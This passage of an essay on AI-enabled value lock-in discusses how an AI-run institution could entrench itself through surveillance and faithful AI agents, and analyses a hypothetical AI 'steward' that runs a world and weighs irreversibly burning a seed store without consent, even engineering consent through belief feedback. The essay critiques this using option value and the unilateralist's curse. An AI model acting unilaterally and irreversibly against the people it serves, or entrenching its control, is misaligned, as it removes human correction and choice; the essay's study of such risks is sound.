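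Finally, the institution has to survive disruption. The authors assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. Natural disasters big enough to threaten it are rare, and most would do their worst damage by blocking the sun with dust, which an AI society with nuclear power could endure. To guard against human enemies, the institution could use surveillance, in the extreme case assigning one AI to watch each person. On one estimate, renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about ten dollars an hour in 2022, and the authors expect the price to fall.

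These steps would weaken the forces that changed or toppled governments in the past:

| Past source of change | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | A new leader has different views from the old one | Stored minds do not age, and resets and supervision keep their goals from drifting |
| Revolt by the regime's own supporters | An army launches a coup, or stands aside during one | Faithful AI agents replace soldiers and officials |
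| Revolt by everyone else | A population overthrows its rulers | Surveillance and overwhelming force prevent it |
| Outside intervention | The Spanish and their local allies conquer the Aztec empire | No outside power remains that is strong enough |
| New technology | The printing press helps Protestantism spread | The institution is too far ahead for an invention to help its rivals, or nothing major is left to invent |

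The evidence on how much leaders' deaths matter is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would have held power only four years longer if people did not age. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons before aging kills them, and the later steps matter more than immortality.

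Finnveden and colleagues claim that lasting institutions are feasible, but they don't claim that anyone will build one. Perhaps almost nobody would set up an institution that they could not later change. Most people might also reach similar views after enough thought, which would make early events matter less. Finnveden and colleagues also leave open whether lasting stability would require extreme measures, since values might settle without much effort in a world where people no longer aged and major inventions had stopped.

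They consider the steps about preserving goals and preventing disruption solid, but are less sure of the step about carrying out intentions, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that lock-in could last millions of years on Earth, which an institution could achieve by stagnating. Over longer periods, they think an encounter with an alien civilisation is the most likely thing to end it.

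The seed-store case assumes the hardest parts of this argument, namely that the steward already works as intended and runs the whole world. If the fire alone weren't enough to make its decision last, the steward might therefore be able to enforce it. But the fact that it works properly now doesn't guarantee that it will in ten thousand years.

### Rivals and distance

Holden Karnofsky had earlier claimed, in a series of essays on AI, that this century might fix the shape of civilisation for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it. *AGI and Lock-in* provides much of the missing detail but does not resolve one of his doubts.

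Karnofsky agrees that technology could remove death, natural disasters and internal disorder as sources of change. He is less sure about competition between societies. A government with complete control at home can still be attacked from abroad, and better technology helps the attacker too. He gives some reasons why competition might end, without claiming that any of them will happen. The first society to develop advanced AI might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead, the major powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space might prove easier to defend than to attack.

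Finnveden and colleagues largely avoid this doubt by starting from an institution that already dominates. They argue that such an institution could exist if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. Their argument is about how a winner keeps its position, so it doesn't settle Karnofsky's question of whether the powers would ever agree or whether one would win outright. The steward has no rival on its own world, so Karnofsky's doubt would apply to it only if ships could arrive from somewhere else.

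Continued rivalry might not keep the future open either. Karnofsky describes one world in which governments lock in whatever they choose, and another in which relentless competition fills the galaxy with the most aggressive and hard-working beings. The competitive world would be unstable from day to day but predictable in the long run. He also describes a truly dynamic future, which people might have to deliberately protect from the other two.

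In a LessWrong discussion of MacAskill's essay, a reader objects that a single culture could not stay uniform across many star systems, because messages cannot travel faster than light and isolated settlements would change in different directions. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the settlements would not need to communicate much if each started with the same error-corrected goals and an agreed procedure for settling later differences. Their reply works only if the settlers' AI does not drift while isolated, which is the part of the argument they are least sure of.

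### From ten years to ten thousand

An enforcer could last ten thousand years even if it can only hold power for a short time at first. MacAskill describes leaders of a world government who can probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. He calls the point at which this process sustains itself "lock-in escape velocity".

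An illustrative calculation shows how the process differs from ordinary political survival. Suppose there are ten periods, the first lasting ten years and each later one twice as long as the one before, for a total of a little over 10,000 years. If the leaders run a 10 per cent risk of losing power in every period, they have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten. If they instead halve the risk each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, their chance rises to about 81 per cent and hardly falls after that. In this second case, most of the danger to them comes in the first few decades, so that is also when everyone else has the best chance of stopping them.

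MacAskill argues that the future could settle into a fixed state even though history has been in constant flux, just as a roulette ball always settles after an unpredictable spin. He is answering people who expect the flux to continue, and who therefore think that the effects of our actions, apart from preventing extinction, will fade over very long periods. He adds the power to design the next generation to the mechanisms in *AGI and Lock-in*. A dictator whose subjects were created to approve of the regime would have little need to spy on them. Similarly, the inhabitants of the steward's world might one day have no wish to see a wild animal, so the steward could truthfully report that nobody objected to its decision.

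MacAskill treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp line between the two. He estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly through things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is a personal judgement rather than a result derived from data. It also depends on AGI arriving soon and setting off explosive technical progress, which many forecasters doubt.

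Such progress would leave less time for corrections. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the last hundred years of history squeezed into ten. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. In the bad tax example, if harm accumulated ten times as fast while voters still had a 10 per cent chance of repealing the tax each year, the expected harm would rise from 10 units to 100.

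### Lock-in that nobody decides

A society can also drift into lock-in without any fire, ruler or decision. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model a group of people who share one AI adviser and repeatedly take noisy measurements of the same unknown quantity to estimate it. The people tell the AI their beliefs, the AI combines them and announces the result, and the people revise their beliefs in response. They mistakenly treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI.

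Let *N* be the number of agents, counting the AI. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group locks in a false belief if

(*N* − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows on one round trip from the people to the AI and back. Above 1, the echo grows exponentially while real evidence builds up steadily, so the echo eventually outweighs the evidence and the probability that beliefs settle on the truth is zero. At or below 1, beliefs settle on the truth with certainty. With a hundred people and one AI, the factor exceeds 1 if both weights exceed 0.1. A larger group does not automatically cross this threshold, because people tend to give each voice less weight as the group grows.

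Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played a hundred people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people held views on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Their opinions, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, clustered near one end on all four topics. Opinions on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg began in two camps and had gathered around 0.9 after 200 rounds. The pattern held in eight runs, but a hundred copies of one model, told to trust an authority, may agree more readily than a hundred people would.

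Evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend also turned downwards when new versions replaced old ones. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed towards less diversity after an update, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers do not know why the drops occurred, and call for randomised experiments. Even if updates did narrow the range of topics, that would not show that any belief had become impossible to change.

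A personal assistant could have a similar effect on one person at a time. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose assistants learn their values and then pull them back towards what the assistants have learned. An assistant's estimate of its user's values is an average that includes the past, so it lags behind when the user changes. Meanwhile, the best values for coping with the world keep shifting, sometimes suddenly. People in the model keep using an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even if the values they share no longer suit their surroundings, a situation the researchers call a trust trap. They find that an assistant that pulls on its user with a fixed strength can hold back useful change, and that a more adaptive form of alignment may reduce the risk. The result assumes that each social environment has a best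 set of values.

Gradual lock-in, unlike the fire, may be reversible, because the quantity being measured still exists. According to the equations of Qiu and colleagues, if people came to trust the AI less and the product stayed below 1, the old echo would fade and fresh measurements would bring beliefs back to the truth. Nobody can take a fresh sample from a burned store. But a gradual drift has no single moment at which someone could object, and people who have grown confident together may see no reason to trust the AI less.

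The steward could even get the consent it lacks in this way. Suppose it waited ten years, during which the inhabitants learned about wild animals mainly by asking the steward, and it treated what they told it as confirmation of its own view. A large majority might then vote to burn the store, but the size of that majority would be very weak evidence that burning it was right.

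## How much is it worth to wait and keep the choice open?

Keeping the seeds in storage costs money every year, and burning them would end that expense immediately. A steward that already thinks releasing the seeds would probably do harm may see no reason to keep paying. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s and found that waiting can be worth the expense even when the evidence so far favours the irreversible act.

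Two papers introduced the idea. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of wild land, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner does not know what the forest will be worth in thirty years. The usual method was to replace the unknown value with its average and check whether the road was still worth building. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk, because the average leaves out the option to wait, learn what the forest is worth, and then decide. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that the method may seem irrational but says that generations of analysts used it, himself included.

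Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value. It is the extra worth of preserving something because one may learn more before deciding. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis from an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives three conditions for it:

- Nobody yet knows how valuable the thing will turn out to be.
- One of the available acts would remove it for good.
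- People who wait can learn more before they have to choose.

Waiting is valuable only if all three conditions hold. If the steward knew for certain that release would be a disaster, it would have nothing to learn by waiting. If someone could regrow the species after the store was destroyed, the steward could burn it now and correct any error later. And if no amount of study could show whether release was a good idea, later deciders would face the same gamble after having paid for more years of storage.

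Learning is the most doubtful condition in the seed-store case. Biologists could find out how long the animals live, how most of them die, and perhaps which of them feel pain. But they can't discover by experiment how much happiness it takes to make up for a painful death. Later decision-makers may think about that question better than the steward does, but that isn't guaranteed.

### A wild grass in Mexico

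In the 1970s a deliberate search of the Sierra de Manantlán, a remote mountain range in western Mexico, found a wild relative of maize that grows back every year. The area where it grew had been due for development. Farmers have to prepare the ground and sow ordinary maize each season, and Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, put the cost of this at about $150 a hectare on 28 million hectares in the United States. A crop that regrew by itself might therefore save around $4 billion a year, though they call the figure highly conjectural.

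Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, used the grass to estimate what waiting would have been worth before anyone knew the grass was there. They assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving the land would bring any future benefit and a 90 per cent chance that developing it would. In either case, the benefit could be at most about $7 billion. Under these assumptions, development would bring an average of $3.111 billion in future benefits and preservation $0.763 billion.

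A planner who looked only at those averages would build at once if building also brought any immediate gain. Fisher and Hanemann found a quasi-option value of $0.328 billion, so the planner should build now only if the immediate gain from building exceeds that from preserving by more than this amount. Waiting has this value because preservation sometimes turns out to be the better choice, and a planner who has waited can still choose it. The example shows that it can be worth keeping the chance of a benefit even when the benefit will probably never arrive. However, the figures are partly invented, and Fisher and Hanemann admit to "cheating", because botanists had already found the grass.

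Estimates from real decisions are scarce and conflicting. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, however, respondents wanted compensation for committing now, without another year to learn, equal to more than 75 per cent of what they would pay for cleaner water.

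### The steward's sum

A short formula can show what keeping the seed store is worth. Let *p* be the chance that release would be good, *G* the benefit if it is good, and *B* the harm if it is bad. Later deciders may get the decision right or wrong, so let *a* be the chance that they release the life if release is good, and *e* the chance that they release it if release is bad. Storage until they decide costs *c*. Keeping the store is then worth

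*p*·*a*·*G* − (1 − *p*)·*e*·*B* − *c*

and destroying it is worth 0, because after the fire there is no benefit, no harm and no bill.

Suppose *p* is 0.4, *G* and *B* are both 100, and *c* is 5. Releasing the life now has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20, so the steward is right not to do it. But suppose later deciders will know for certain whether release is good. They will release the life in the 40 per cent of cases where it is and leave the store shut in the rest. Keeping the store is therefore worth 0.4 × 100 − 5, or 35, which the steward would lose by burning it.

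Real people would make mistakes. The table keeps *p*, *G* and *c* as they were and varies the rest.

| Later deciders | *a* | *e* | *B* | Keeping is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know for certain | 1 | 0 | 100 | 35 |
| Are fairly reliable | 0.9 | 0.2 | 100 | 19 |
| Release in half of the bad cases | 0.9 | 0.5 | 100 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | −15 |
| Are very careful, but a mistake is ten times worse | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 1 |
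| Are fairly reliable, but a mistake is ten times worse | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1,000 | −89 |

If *a* is 0.9, keeping the store is better than burning it as long as *e* stays below (36 − 5) ÷ 60, or about 0.52. The steward should therefore leave the choice to later deciders even if they would be wrong in half of the bad cases. They do need some ability to tell good cases from bad ones, because keeping the store for people who would decide by tossing a coin is worse than burning it. If *B* rises to 1,000, the limit on *e* falls to about 0.05, so the steward would need later deciders who almost never release the life by mistake.

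The steward's argument about wild animals affects only *p* and *B*. If later deciders never release the life when release is bad, *e* is 0 and *B* drops out of the formula, however large it is. Keeping the store can be worthwhile even when *p* is low. If the steward is 90 per cent sure that release would be harmful, but later deciders will know for certain, keeping the store is worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, which is still above zero. So destroying the store is better than keeping it only if storage costs too much or the steward distrusts later deciders.

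The formula leaves out everything the inhabitants could do with the samples without releasing them, such as research or breeding crops. It also treats *G* as fixed, although Fisher and Krutilla argue that the value of natural things tends to rise. Technology lets people make more goods but not more wilderness, so wilderness becomes relatively scarcer. This would no longer hold if the inhabitants learned to rebuild species from their genomes. Finally, the formula does not account for the complaint that the steward never asked anyone.

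### Option value and the value of information

The same numbers give the quasi-option value itself. Let *R* be what release turns out to be worth, which is 100 or −100. The quasi-option value is

E[max(*R*, 0)] − max(E[*R*], 0)

where E stands for the average over what might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result for someone who learns *R* and then chooses whether to release the life, which is 40. The second is the best average result for someone who must fix a plan in advance. That person should never release the life, and so gets 0. The difference is 40, and storage costs 5, which leaves the 35 found above. Quasi-option value can't be negative, because someone who learns more can always stick to the old plan.

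Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that quasi-option value differs from the value of information. Quasi-option value is what the information is worth to someone who has kept the choice open. The value of information is how much the prospect of learning improves the whole decision, including whether to keep the choice open. If nobody would ever learn anything, the steward's best course would be to burn the store, for a value of 0. If perfect knowledge is on the way, its best course is to keep the store, for a value of 35. The information is therefore worth 35, while the quasi-option value is 40.

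The difference matters if storage is expensive. If it cost 50 instead of 5, keeping the store would be worth −10 even if later deciders would know everything. The steward should then burn it whether or not anyone would learn more, so the information would be worth nothing to the steward's decision. The quasi-option value would still be 40, but that is less than the 50 it would cost to keep the store.

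A large quasi-option value therefore does not prove that waiting is right. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) corrected the economist Myrick Freeman for confusing quasi-option value with the overall advantage of preservation, which can be negative. They quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible act may still be right. Irreversibility is a consideration against the act, which a planner weighs with everything else. Adding the 40 to the 35 would count the value of learning twice, because the 35 already includes it.

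Hanemann also found that some of these results need changing when the choice is not all or nothing: if a planner can develop any fraction of an area, the prospect of learning more does not always mean developing less of it now. Fisher and Krutilla recover the original result by dividing the land into plots and judging each separately, provided that the value of one plot doesn't depend on what happens to the others. The steward could not judge each species in the store separately, burning a parasite and keeping a flower, because the value of a predator depends on whether its prey survives. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the preference for delay holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails if people are very unwilling to give up something now for more later.

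### When only acting teaches

So far, the inhabitants have learned by waiting and studying, but Freeman pointed out that people can sometimes learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for some development. Off the coast of California, for example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to be worth extracting. Fisher and Hanemann think preservation is usually different, since researchers find out whether a plant contains a useful drug by studying the plant, and clearing its habitat teaches them nothing about it.

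The steward cannot use this argument to justify burning the store, because the fire would not show whether release would have been good, and it would destroy the samples researchers needed to find out. The argument does support releasing a few species in a small area, perhaps an island, to see how the animals fare.

How large such a trial should be depends on how quickly people learn from it. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything, so the smallest possible trial would be enough. Fisher and Hanemann reply that a larger one may be best if people learn a little more from each further step. Fisher and Krutilla also cite work by Viscusi and Zeckhauser showing that it can be worth acting just to find out whether the act is reversible. The inhabitants might release some beetles on the island mainly to see whether they could catch them all again.

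A trial is less useful if the harm appears late. Fisher and Krutilla give the example of chemicals in old refrigerators that damage the ozone layer. Most of these chemicals escape after people have scrapped the refrigerators, and the skin cancers follow later still, so much of the damage would already be on its way before anyone could learn from the experiment. A species released on an island could likewise look harmless for twenty years and then reach the mainland. The inhabitants would be wise to learn what they can from the samples first, and then to start with animals that cannot swim or fly.

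### Later deciders who choose badly

The case for keeping the store depends on whoever decides later, and several writers on human extinction have argued that this dependence is the weakest part of the argument from option value. Some people doubt that humanity's long-term future will be good, because humans or their successors might spread enormous suffering through space. Rozendal's *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* recounts Bostrom and MacAskill's answer that nobody needs to settle this now, because wiser descendants can choose not to expand, or even to die out, whereas extinction would leave nobody to choose.

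Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, think that letting our descendants choose whether to expand is worth only a little. They would have to decide better than we could. They would probably understand the universe better than we do, but they would also need good values, the will to act on them when expansion was profitable, and enough coordination to stop any single group from expanding alone. A little progress in each respect would not be enough to make a whole civilisation hold back. And any expansion by people wise and cooperative enough to hold back would probably have gone fairly well.

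Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as AI systems with goals their makers did not intend. Those agents could stop but would not. Rozendal, whose piece comes from a master's thesis, makes the same point by sorting futures by whether people can change course and whether they want to. The option to change course has value only where both are true, and people are least likely to need it in those futures.

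The steward's formula treats *e* and *B* as separate numbers, which hides this problem. Suppose that, if release is bad, there is a 90 per cent chance that later deciders are conscientious. They release the life by mistake 5 per cent of the time, but carefully enough to limit the harm to 100 units. There is a 10 per cent chance that they are indifferent to animals, in which case they release the life 90 per cent of the time and do 1,000 units of harm. On average, *e* is 0.135 and *B* is 190, and with *a* at 0.9 the formula values keeping the store at about 16. But the worst harm and the worst judgement occur together. Calculating the two groups separately and adding the results gives about −26, so a steward that used the averages would keep a store that, by its own estimates, it should burn.

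The critics do not conclude that extinction would be better. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a forum post that collects several versions of the objection, recommends working to make the future better if humanity survives. The steward could likewise try to lower *e* by publishing what it knows about the animals' lives or helping the inhabitants agree on rules for any release. Burning the store would reduce both *e* and *a* to 0, preventing every good release along with the bad ones.

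The post also quotes Lukas Gloor, a critic who still thinks option value raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit", because our descendants will know more than we do and may discover considerations that change how we see the risks. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modeled the value of the future as probably lying between −0.9 and 0.9 on an arbitrary scale, and found that the option was worth 0.07, which is small but favors keeping the choice open.

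A steward that kept the store could still burn it if it saw indifferent people coming to power. In the example above, keeping the store would break even again if the steward had roughly an even chance of recognising them and acting in time. Gloor would answer that the worst futures tend to arrive when things unexpectedly pass a point of no return, so a steward that waits may be too late to act. The value of waiting therefore depends on how much warning the steward could expect, and the genebank staff in Syria had far more warning than those in Sudan.

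### From extinction to a seed store

The objection is weaker for a seed store than for humanity as a whole, mainly because indifference has a different effect. In the extinction debate, the danger is that a civilisation keeps expanding unless its members make a great effort to stop. Indifferent agents would not make that effort, and others would suffer as a side effect of whatever those agents were doing. Frozen embryos, by contrast, stay frozen unless someone thaws them and raises the animals. People who care nothing for animals would be more likely to cut the store's budget than to breed large herds of antelope from it. They might let the samples die, which would lower *a* but not raise *e*.

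The steward should fear later deciders who have a reason to release the stored life. Some might want animals to hunt, and others might love wild places but give little thought to how most of the creatures there die. Malicious rulers are a danger too, but they would hardly need the store, since they could torment livestock or one another. The harm in *B* should include only the suffering that would not happen without the stored samples. For a truly malicious ruler, that may be a small part of the total.

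Other features of the case favour the steward. One group with access is enough to cause a bad release, even if everyone else holds back. The risk also builds up over time. If there were a 1 per cent chance of a bad release in each decade, *e* would pass the limit of 0.52 after a little more than 700 years, even if storage cost no more than before. The harm might also spread beyond one world. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention the possibility that settlers might take animals to other planets to make those planets habitable, and the steward could argue that *B* should include all the animals born there.

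While the steward runs the world, it can keep the vault closed, so its fear has to be about a time when it has lost power or changed its mind. The objection is strongest if the steward expects to lose control suddenly to people who are keen on wildlife but care little about suffering, and weakest if it expects a long and orderly future in which the inhabitants study the question. A steward worried about suddenly losing control could spend the intervening years making that less likely, which would help with much more than the seed store.

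One commenter on the forum post adds that option value works best when the person who keeps the option will also be the one to use it. Humanity might reflect for centuries and still choose what the commenter would call a horror. The inhabitants could likewise choose what the steward would call a horror, and this makes *e* ambiguous, because the steward counts a release as an error if it is bad by the steward's standards. Suppose the inhabitants study the animals for a hundred years, accept every fact the steward has given them, and release the animals anyway because they think a world with wild creatures in it is worth the suffering. The steward would count this as a mistake, but the inhabitants would say they simply disagreed. If the steward treats all such disagreement as error, it can set *e* as high as it likes, and the formula will then favor burning the store.

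## How far can an agent trust its own long-term judgement?

Suppose twenty officials each hold a key to the seed store, and any one of them could burn it. They all want what is best for their world. Burning the store would be a mistake, but each official has a 5 per cent chance of judging it a good idea. If they judge independently and act on their conclusions, the chance that all twenty leave the store alone is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The chance that it burns is therefore about 64 per cent.

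This is the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom and colleagues derive from a simple model. An act has a true value *V*, which nobody knows. Each of *N* agents forms an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that an error is no greater than *x*. If the act is harmful, *V* is negative, and an agent wrongly approves of the act when the error is greater than −*V*. The chance of this is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and the chance that at least one agent acts is

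1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ = 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

If *F*(−*V*) is less than 1, repeatedly multiplying it by itself brings it close to 0, so somebody in a large enough group is almost certain to act. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the act's harm equals one standard deviation of those errors. One agent then has a 16 per cent chance of approving the act, and a group of five has a 58 per cent chance of doing it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, note an exception: if errors have a maximum size and the act's harm exceeds it, nobody makes a big enough mistake to approve the act.

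The agents in the model are unselfish, and they underestimate the act's value as often as they overestimate it. But whether the act happens depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to get further from the truth as the group grows, even though the average estimate tends to get closer.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes, because the most pessimistic member of a group can block a good plan. A steward who burns the store permanently vetoes releasing the life in it. But a keyholder who opened the vault and released the animals would also be acting alone, so the steward could cite the curse as a reason not to keep the store. This is a fair worry, though the inhabitants could also address it by having fewer keys.

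### Three ways to hold back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents who could each act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so. The reduction should be large enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse if everyone followed the principle. Their paper describes three ways to apply it.

One remedy is for the agents to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This may remove the disagreement, but the agents may not know who the others are, and well-informed people often still disagree. Sometimes the disagreement is about whether to share the information at all, as when scientists debate whether to publish a dangerous discovery.

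Agents can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone. Careful bidders at an auction bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually someone who overestimated its value. Similarly, an agent can ask what an act is probably worth, assuming everyone else has judged it a bad idea. In an example where true values and errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent should act on any estimate above 0. With two agents, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

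The last method, moral deference, lets agents keep their opinions but requires them to follow a rule about whether they may act on them. Bostrom and colleagues sum it up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The rule might be to obey existing laws, to hold a majority vote or, where no vote is possible, to act only if a majority would probably approve. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and waited until a conference at Asilomar set guidelines the next year. Even a rule that only the tallest person may act would lift the curse, but it would not protect against that person's poor judgement.

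The steward's world already has a rule of that kind, because only the steward can burn the store.

### One agent, many years

The unilateralist's curse also applies to a single steward that decides repeatedly over time. With one agent, *N* is 1 and the chance of wrongly burning the store in a single decision is just *p*. But the steward can reopen a decision to keep the store, and each time it does, it has another chance to make the mistake of burning it, which it can't undo.

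Suppose the steward reviews every year whether to burn the store, that burning it would always be a mistake, and that each review has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly favouring it. One wrong review is enough to destroy the store, so the chance that it burns within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A steward that erred a tenth as often would have about a 10 per cent chance of burning it within a century and about a 63 per cent chance within a thousand years. Bostrom and colleagues remark that groups which keep facing such choices will undertake too many initiatives, and the steward also faces its choice repeatedly.

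This calculation assumes that each year's error is independent. If the steward could go wrong only through a fixed flaw in its values, it would burn the store at the first review or never, and the risk over a century would stay at 1 per cent. If its chance of error halved every year as it learned, the total risk would be about 2 per cent. A real system's risk would probably fall between these figures and the 63 per cent. Updates from its developers, new evidence and changes in how a question is worded could each produce a new mistake.

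A steward that remembers its earlier verdicts is less likely to act on a mistaken one. Suppose burning and keeping the store are initially equally likely to be right, and each review gives the right answer three times in four. Four reviews favour keeping the store and the fifth favours burning it. From the fifth review alone, the steward would put the chance that burning is right at 75 per cent. From all five, if they were independent, it would put the chance at 1 in 28, or less than 4 per cent. It should therefore treat the fifth verdict as a fluke unless it learned something important just before that review.

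*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay for people who campaign on the welfare of AI systems, applies similar reasoning to timing. If someone takes a step long before their allies would have, they have some evidence that they moved too early. Without a record, a steward whose developers regularly reset it to an earlier, tested state could not reason this way, because it would approach every review as if it were the first.

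### What copies add

The steward might instead ask twenty copies of itself. If any copy could light the fire on its own, and each erred independently 5 per cent of the time, the risk that at least one would light it by mistake would again be 64 per cent. If the copies always erred together, the risk would be only 5 per cent, but their unanimous verdict would be no more reliable than a single copy's.

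Even a small flaw shared by every copy of an AI limits how much their agreement can prove. Suppose that something in the training leads every copy to the same wrong answer on 1 per cent of questions. Twenty copies will then all agree on a wrong answer at least 1 per cent of the time, and using twenty thousand copies would not lower that minimum.

Even different AI models share many errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 language models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had picked among the nine wrong answers at random, the most popular one would have drawn about 23 per cent of the models. Across the 160 questions, the actual share ranged fairly evenly from that level to 100 per cent. Some of these questions may have had faulty answer keys, which would make agreement on a correct answer look like a shared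 mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer on 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. This may be partly because they fail mainly on questions with a tempting wrong answer, but it still makes consulting several of the best models a less reliable way to get independent opinions.

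*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but the vote did not always select it. This result also helps the steward's side, since the best model did better alone than the group did by voting. However, the researchers knew which model was best only because they had an answer key, and there is no answer key for judgements about the next thousand years.

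Copies of one model should share even more errors than different models do. The designers of a lasting institution might give each copy a different briefing. This can catch mistakes that depend on wording or chance, but not mistakes that all the copies learned in training.

The steward therefore faces a dilemma when it cites its own consistency. Repeating its yearly reviews for centuries is dangerous if their errors are independent, because each review is another chance to make a mistake. If the reviews tend to err together, a hundred that agree are hardly better evidence than one.

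### Is the curse as bad as it looks?

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but questions the assumption that one agent's approval is enough to bring about the result, because he thinks institutions often keep the problem in check. Many cities could afford to spray particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, yet it seems very unlikely that one would do so over the rest of the world's objections. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later tests exist to catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he says future AI belongs to all three. In the steward's case, there is no check comparable to a drug trial between the verdict and the fire.

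The online essay that calls the curse mostly good cites people in history who did good by defying those around them, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, so a principle of conformity would slow progress further. This challenges the assumption that nothing else pushes the group towards inaction.

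Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done good by offsetting too much deference to authority. In their 2013 version they admit it is embarrassing that their principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They also suggest that the mavericks may have been lucky, since thousands of acts of defiance in favour of science may have been one large gamble that happened to succeed.

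The appeal to history doesn't carry over well to an AI that runs a world. Nobody can dismiss or jail it, and it has no friends to lose, so the pressures that restrained Semmelweis would hardly restrain it. The essay's list also includes Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report an attack. He relied on his own judgement, but to avoid starting something nobody could have stopped.

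*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* questions a different assumption, that agents take their own impressions at face value. In its example, several scientists can each publish a risky paper. Publishing is equally likely to be good or bad, and the scientists form independent impressions with the same probability of being right. Suppose everyone plans to publish if their impression is favourable. A scientist with a favourable impression should notice that the decision matters only if nobody else publishes, which means that everybody else's impression was unfavourable. With three or more scientists, publishing is probably a bad idea in that case, so the scientist should stay silent, contrary to the plan.

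Always staying silent also fails, because if everyone did so, a scientist could learn nothing about the others' impressions from their silence, and should publish if the scientist's own impression was favourable. One stable solution is for each scientist with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time, and less often as the group grows. The table applies the argument to fifteen scientists whose impressions are right 75 per cent of the time, assuming the two kinds of error are equally bad.

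| How the group decides | Publishes when it should not | Stays silent when it should publish |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own impression | 99% | Almost never |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

In the second row, each scientist with a favourable impression publishes about 15 per cent of the time. The chance of wrongful publication then no longer approaches certainty as the group grows, but it remains far higher than under a majority vote. Each scientist also has to know how many others there are and how reliable they are, and trust them to reason the same way.

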